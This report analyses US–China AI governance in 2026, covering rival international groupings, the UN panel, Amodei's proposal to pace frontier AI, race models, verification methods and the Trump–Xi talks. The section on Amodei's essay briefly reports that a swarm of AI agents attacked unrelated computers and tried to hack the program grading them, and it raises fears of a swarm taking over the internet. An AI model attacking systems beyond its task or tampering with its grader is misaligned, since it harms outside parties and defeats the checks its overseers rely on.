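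China seems ready to pay for some of the promised help. At the July conference Xi pledged 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the same conference, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other national departments issued a plan for AI cooperation with measures in eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Such help may be worth more than a vote in SC 42 to a country with few engineers and no data centre.

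### Who belongs to which group

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from a site better known for cars, names all the original signatories. With the eight that signed on 30 and 31 July, the list is:

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
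| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of the countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration by February 2026 is on this list. On the whole, the two groups are separate camps. Pax Silica's early members are mostly rich countries or important suppliers, and several have defence treaties with the United States. WAICO's early members are mostly developing countries, and some, such as Iran and Cuba, are under heavy American sanctions.

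The division between the camps is less clear across a wider set of countries. Kenya is the clearest case of a country in both, as a founder of WAICO and a member of the network of AI safety institutes, which has run its joint tests without China. The BRICS group of emerging economies is split, with Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa in WAICO, and India and the United Arab Emirates in Pax Silica. In Southeast Asia, Singapore joined Pax Silica, while most of its neighbours joined WAICO.

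American export policy does not match the division between the camps either. Of the five countries the November 2026 rule identified as likely routes for chips into China, three are in WAICO, but Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica. Officials gave more weight to where chips were going than to which agreements a government had signed.

Most of WAICO's members probably see little reason to choose between the United States and China. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, as quoted by TNW, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". A government can accept a Chinese training programme on those terms and still run its ministries on American software.

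### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN is the one forum that includes both camps. In 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, China sponsored one on helping developing countries with AI, and each supported the other's.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Governments discuss policy at the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules. The panel is also not supposed to recommend particular policies.

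China's plan had called for both mechanisms a month before the vote, but China was not alone in supporting them. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the mechanisms to become a valuable tool.

The Trump administration took the opposite view. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China. The United States still took part in the first dialogue in July, where, according to TNW, its delegates argued that heavy regulation would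 stifle breakthroughs. The Chinese delegates presented China's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

The American objection has some merit. A report that 40 people from around the world can agree on may be slow and bland, and some of the governments calling for sovereignty over AI want to control what their citizens read. But the panel doesn't write rules, so it is hard to see what the United States gained by voting against it. An agreed account of the evidence would be useful for shared safety standards even if nobody regulated anything.

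China's support for the UN is also in some tension with WAICO, which is outside the UN. Chinese officials say the two will complement each other, and Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. They could complement each other in practice, because the UN mechanisms produce discussion and reports while WAICO is meant to run projects. However, China has far more say over an organisation it proposed and hosts than over one with 193 members, and that may have been part of WAICO's appeal.

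### Whether American absence cedes the rules

Wong and Fedasiuk argued in May 2026, two months before the signing in Shanghai, that the United States was leaving China to shape the rules for AI. Those rules are still forming, and a country that helps write them can lock in its technological lead and give its companies an advantage abroad. If Chinese regulatory standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They added that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards even where no government adopts them, and that Beijing gains goodwill even if its diplomacy has little substance.

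A country with no AI law, whose officials have trained in China, might draft a rule requiring every chatbot to go through a government review and refuse to discuss a disputed border. A Chinese company could comply quickly because it has dealt with similar requirements at home. An American company would have to build a censored version and explain it to critics in Washington, or leave the country's market.

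This account of how influence could work is reasonable but mostly a prediction. Governments such as Brazil's and Indonesia's have their own politics and are unlikely to copy Chinese law just because they joined WAICO. The governments most attracted to political controls on chatbots might well have adopted them anyway. The United States has also been only partly absent. It has opposed the UN panel and stayed out of WAICO, but it attended the Geneva dialogue and remains one of the most influential countries in SC 42.

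The action plan calls for diplomats to argue the American case in international bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk's criticism therefore applies most strongly to what the administration did afterwards. Voting with one other country against 117 is a poor way to win support for American standards. An official in Washington could answer that the United States does better by selling good products, because international bodies give every small country a vote, but that is not the approach the plan takes.

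### The Chinese case against race thinking

Chinese leaders blame the American idea of a race for dividing AI governance. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not a "solo performance" by one country. He also urged cooperation without rivalries, according to *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026). They argue, roughly, that a government that thinks only one country can win will keep technology from its rival and press its allies to do the same. Countries outside the alliance would then build their own arrangements, leaving the world with separate systems that nobody would have chosen.

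Evidence supports parts of this. American officials wrote that their country must win, asked allies to copy its export controls and set up a group without China. China proposed WAICO after the safety institutes had formed a network that did not include China. But China's 2017 plan already aimed for leadership in AI and its standards, years before the chip controls, and WAICO, Beijing's preferred form of cooperation, has its headquarters in Shanghai. China's rules on political content, which are the hardest to reconcile with other countries' rules, come from the party's own concerns.

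The programmes the two countries run are also more alike than their speeches. Mbachu describes young people in Burkina Faso learning digital skills based on American technology at a US-sponsored centre. In Suzhou, near Shanghai, trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation and the Chinese perspective on AI.

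## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

American politicians also cite the rivalry with China at home, usually to argue against new rules for AI companies. They reason that rules slow American companies, and since China will not slow down, every American rule helps China. In 2025 they used this argument mainly against state laws. In September 2026 President Trump used it to reject a call by the head of a leading AI company to slow the whole field.

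### The argument against state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, so the states were writing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban, such as Senator Ted Cruz, said that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back and help China. The Senate struck out the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In September California adopted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In November Trump warned that China would easily catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard, and in December he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

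Part of this case would hold even without a race with China, because complying with a single federal law would cost less than complying with fifty different laws. China matters only to the stronger claim that the federal standard should be light. That claim would be more convincing if Chinese developers faced few rules themselves, and the evidence on this is mixed. They must meet political content requirements that no American company faces at home. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to products for the public. It also quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who thinks Beijing's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. Some scholars believe that the idea of an AI race has shaped Chinese regulation too. If so, officials in each country can use the other's leniency to justify their own.

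### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work and testing can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

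Pacing would not stop companies from training models. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, models were good subjects for study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

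The second step depends on China. Amodei, quoted by Qian, wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wanted to widen the lead, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposals: restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, prevent smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. Amodei believed these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds measures against unauthorised distillation.

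A follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the plan into five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also opposed broad federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This put him at odds with the White House in the older dispute as well.

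### Replies in Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind endorsed the first essay within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express. None of them named a rate. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", said the United States was leading China, and wanted to keep that lead because whoever wins AI "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead the way on AI safety regulation, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Both men accepted that AI needed "guardrails". Although the administration refused to slow down, it later advocated safety measures similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

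David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, made the most substantial objection. He said that China had already rejected slowing down, and that the United States could not check whether China kept a promise. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could each verify some of the other's commitments on nuclear weapons.

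Chinese officials and state media also objected to the essay, but for other reasons. The Foreign Ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A social media account linked to state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation was growing. These statements are mainly complaints about containment. They do not support Sacks's claim that China had already refused to slow down, though none of the speakers offered to do so.

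Some American critics thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Requiring a certificate for each new capability could freeze the ranking of companies with Anthropic at the top. The New Indian Express reports that Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested, because it shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for the state, not the bank. These are good reasons for the government to choose the evaluators, but much weaker reasons to have no evaluators at all.

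Sacks also thought that leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and that legal liability already gave them a reason to make their models safe. Liability does make a company pay for some harm to strangers, but only after it happens, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### Whether race messages persuade the public

Politicians presumably expect voters to respond to talk of a race. The best direct test of this is an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three short messages, which made a nationalist case for American leadership, warned of the risks of an arms race, or appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to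 fall behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

Most of the messages had little effect. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one exception, the warning about an arms race, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read this warning were also more likely to treat the two statements as alternatives, while the other groups agreed with both about equally.

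The nationalist message, which was closest to what politicians say, had no clear effect. The one effect found in six comparisons might be due to chance, and a few sentences in a survey are a poor test of how years of speeches affect voters. The experiment was also about military spending and predates ChatGPT, so it shows little about how voters would now weigh competition with China against safety rules.

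More recent surveys have measured attitudes without testing race messages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation and found the strongest support in China, Britain and the United States. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. If talk of a race keeps the United States from regulating, it probably does so more by influencing officials than by reducing public demand for regulation.

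### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei's plan depends on having a lead to give up, but he did not say how large it had to be. In *The Race to What?*, published the day after reports of the essay appeared, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities the United States had to lead on, by how much and for how long. In December 2026, Qian described asking a similar question of people in Washington who wanted tougher export controls so that the United States would feel safe enough to slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian thought American policy implied the answer "the larger, the better".

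Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. Whatever the tests show, people keep finding other reasons for alarm, such as China's electricity supply or its stated plans. They mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the general picture. Qian argues that unless someone addresses this anxiety, "get ahead first" can be used indefinitely as an argument against slowing down.

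This is a fair criticism of a policy with no stopping point. A defender could reply that nobody can say how large a lead is enough because nobody knows how much a lead is worth in a war, and that wanting a margin is prudent when unsure. But someone who would never consider any lead large enough is not really offering to slow down later.

The size of the necessary lead also depends on what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would slow too, because they benefit from following closely. They distil American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and use methods that others have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow.

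The longer figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress. The institute estimated that the top American companies had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which would mean a lead of about 13 months based on past trends. It then estimated that Chinese companies made up about half of that through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies held finished models back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for something new to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

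The evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that relates the size of a lead to safety. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not mind who succeeds when e is 0,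 and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s.

1. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff is its chance of success, which is then just under s − Δ.
2. If the laggard stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. The laggard's payoff is s(1 − e).
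3. The laggard gains by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. In symbols, s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and their figure for average risk agrees with it. If the two capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, the average lead is µ/3, so the average risk is 1 − µ/(3e) as long as µ is no larger than e. When e is below 1, the game also has less safe stable outcomes, in which the laggard threatens to cut its safety further than it would want to if it won. The formula leaves out these threats.

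| Lead (Δ) | How much each side minds losing (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Doubling the lead, Δ, reduces the risk by the same amount as halving e. Δ is measured as a fraction of the capability a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones. If complete precautions delayed a team by 15 months and the leader was six months ahead, Δ would be 0.4.

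### Where the two camps stand in the model

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that e is close to 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". If e is fixed at 1, the only way to reduce the risk is to lengthen the lead, which is the purpose of chip controls. But in the model, a leader uses its lead to take more precautions, so a government that believes it is ahead has some room for safety rules. Trump's claim that the US leads China therefore weakens his case against such rules.

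Amodei's plan fits the formula better because he wants to increase Δ and then use it for safety. The formula also answers Qian's question in principle. A lead is large enough when Δ equals e, and any longer lead adds no safety. Nobody can express this threshold in months, because nobody knows how long complete precautions would take or what value of e to use.

The derivation uses the laggard's e, because the leader is trying not to provoke the laggard. Here, e is how much China's leaders would mind an American victory. Export controls might raise both e and the American lead, Δ. If they doubled Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled e from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%. Beijing's angry reaction to the essay is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although angry statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would risk.

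Leaders who come to fear a disaster more also have a lower e, even if they dislike their rivals as much as before. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) centres its model on this fear. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, e is then W/(1 + C). If losing is worth nothing (W = 1) and the catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), e is only 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

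Roussel and colleagues give each state only two choices, to pause or to race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find four possible situations. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear losing the race more, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The New Indian Express places Amodei's essay in this last situation, because he assumes that China will keep going and wants export controls to stop it from overtaking. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

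### What the model leaves out

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that even the smallest advantage decides the race, that the teams choose once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Relaxing these assumptions changes some of its conclusions, particularly those about openness.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows every team's. This would be a problem for Amodei, whose first step is to let outsiders see more. But Emery, Park and Trager find in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive.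 Otherwise openness tends to help, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. Progress in AI depends partly on luck and on different technical approaches, so a small lead is unlikely to be that decisive.

Firms that can observe and respond to each other have further reasons to be open. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop permanently. If each firm can immediately detect that the other has stopped, they stop at a predictable point. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster. Very low trust has the same result, because neither firm expects the other to respond rationally. At intermediate levels of trust, however, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

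In the later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms race when the danger from getting ahead of safety research is low, and slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty, when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Secret internal models make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Both papers are mainly about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

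*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the common assumption that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, so the benefit of racing is smaller than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out this response over time, as well as the possibility that a laggard speeds up by copying the leader.

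These models show that racing is rational only under certain beliefs about the danger, the rival and the value of winning. Politicians on both sides usually leave these beliefs unstated. None of the models can determine whether the United States should slow down in a particular year.

### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

Sacks treated verification as a single problem, but it depends on what the countries agree to do. Kumari reports that Amodei wanted any agreement with China either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. His essay has four levels of agreement, and some are much easier to check than others:

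| Agreement | Available or proposed checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on certain uses, such as making biological weapons | Test whether released models refuse to help | Secret government programmes |
| Testing for acute risks, with a global standards body | Repeat each other's tests on released models | Models that companies keep private |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Evaluators inside companies, with access to research records | No agreed unit of speed |
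| A substantial limit on overall progress | Counts of chips and data centres, and records of large training runs | Smuggled chips, and chips that keep no trustworthy records |

Foreign testers can already check much about the best Chinese models at the first two levels, because most of these models are open-weight. The American and British institutes did not need Beijing's permission to test Kimi K3. Chinese testers would find it harder to check the best American models, which are closed, so in this respect China has more reason than the United States to complain about verification.

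The third level is much harder. Amodei compared a speed limit to the SALT agreements of the Cold War, which capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column prefers the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance.

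Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see more than satellites can. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it is hard to imagine Moonshot giving Americans the access an employee has, or Anthropic giving it to Chinese officials, because the evaluators might learn the company's best methods. American export rules could also restrict what American evaluators share with companies on the Entity List. Evaluators from a neutral country might be more acceptable, though they too would learn valuable secrets.

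*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a method for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training run, and inspectors would later check that the records could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply. The method would need reliable software on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and inspectors would have to account for chips already smuggled into China. It would also do little to reveal algorithmic improvements that needed no additional chips.

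Sacks is therefore largely right about the more ambitious agreements, at least for now. His objection is weaker against narrow ones. It is also a reason to develop better checks, because a government that refuses to work on verification until it exists will still be unable to verify agreements in five years. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop such checks.

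The United States could also slow down a little without an agreement. josefely doubts a slowdown by one country would work, while ChinaTalk thinks American companies could slow down and keep much of their lead. The disagreement matters most for a long slowdown, because a few months of additional testing would probably be safe under either view if Chinese companies are still several months behind.

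### A ceiling based on perplexity

Pacing also needs a measure of how capable models are. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI nevertheless proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

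Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to the word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. If it gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so the agreement would limit models' ability by setting a minimum perplexity.

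Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A company at the limit could use this to make its model much better at hacking but no better at predicting text. This objection is serious, since the agents that alarmed Amodei were dangerous because of their actions.

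Chinese developers could join such an agreement, and the measurement would not be especially difficult. Models split text into pieces differently, so testers would have to calculate a score per character or per byte. They would also need texts in both Chinese and English. Anyone with enough hardware could test an open-weight model, but the texts would have to stay secret until the test, and both sides would have to trust whoever kept them. Access would still be a problem for models that companies had not released.

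A common ceiling would also affect the two countries differently. American companies would reach it first and, unless they could show that their safeguards were good enough, would have to wait there while Chinese companies caught up. Chinese companies could therefore accept the limit without giving up much at first, while the Trump administration would see its lead shrink. Amodei's condition that democracies stay ahead would also be hard to meet. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race between two teams is most dangerous when they start level, so the limits would have to hold until both sides had safeguards they could demonstrate.

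Chinese officials might still see an American proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The September comment from the state-linked account called for safety rules to work on American companies first. If OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a limit before asking anyone in China to do so, that would partly meet the demand.

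## The Trump–Xi talks on AI risk in 2026

In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI development but agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and each time American officials announced some agreement on AI. These talks are some evidence against the claim that framing AI as a race makes shared safety standards impossible. But many of the announcements came from only one side, some in television interviews. By early December there was still no published test, threshold or reporting rule.

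### Geneva, Lima and Busan

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The Chinese account was vaguer than the American one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted, and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They are not known to have held a second round before Biden left office.

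In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government explained how the other could verify this, and there was little sign that either had planned to let a computer decide. But the statement concerned one specific decision, and both governments published it in nearly the same words. The 2026 announcements were seldom as specific, and the two governments' versions seldom matched as closely.

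Trump and Xi may have first discussed AI risk in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, at a meeting mainly about the trade truce. Xi listed AI as a possible area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. According to The Diplomat, it was unclear how the White House had responded.

### Beijing, May 2026

On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices. It was meant to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported for Reuters. Officials worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed serious flaws in software that banks and other companies relied on.

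Both governments then left AI out of their main written accounts. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the same day, does not mention it, and neither does the next day's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in reply to a question that the presidents had agreed to hold a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

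The two governments had agreed to talk, but Bessent had announced something more specific that China did not confirm. The lack of confirmation does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since officials may not have settled the wording. Beijing soon became warmer about the idea. Tian (2026), *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reports that the party newspaper *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States.

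China had its own reasons to want talks, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explained in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington consider giving China some protection for defensive purposes. That would be difficult to arrange. Semafor noted a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos.

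### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned discussions as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. The Chinese state account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions the AI discussions only in its headline and one sentence.

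Bessent had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report, describes two kinds of message under discussion. One would warn that a rogue AI was operating somewhere in the world. The other would explain that an autonomous system had done something the other side might mistake for an attack.

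People familiar with the plan told Politico that the channel was basically Bessent and He contacting each other, with no formal body of experts behind them, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They added that China had not yet publicly agreed to the plan.

Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet, the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that there would be a channel and a November dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to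 set up AI safety channel*. This was the best-supported agreement of the year, because both governments put it in writing.

The agreement was still a plan to build something. The White House also said that week that a new Board of Trade, which the presidents had chartered in May, had begun operating. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's Commerce Ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November, seven weeks after the White House statement. A White House statement that a body exists may therefore mean only that the presidents have approved it.

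According to the White House fact sheet, Xi also agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media continued to use "artificial intelligence" in their English reports. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is another reason to check American announcements against Chinese ones.

The presidents agreed separately that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. If an AI system behaved dangerously during a military exercise, the incident might therefore fall under both channels, and neither government has explained which one officials would use.

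### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out plans for the Dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also set up the direct channel for serious incidents. VOA noted that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, the channel was still on the agenda for Bessent and He's talks in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), which added that their earlier talks had produced little.

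Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released its new chip rule. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Both sides also promised greater cooperation on AI. NDTV reported that the United States had not yet published its own account.

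Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Back in Washington, he announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but again gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treated this as a significant change, since Trump had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race.

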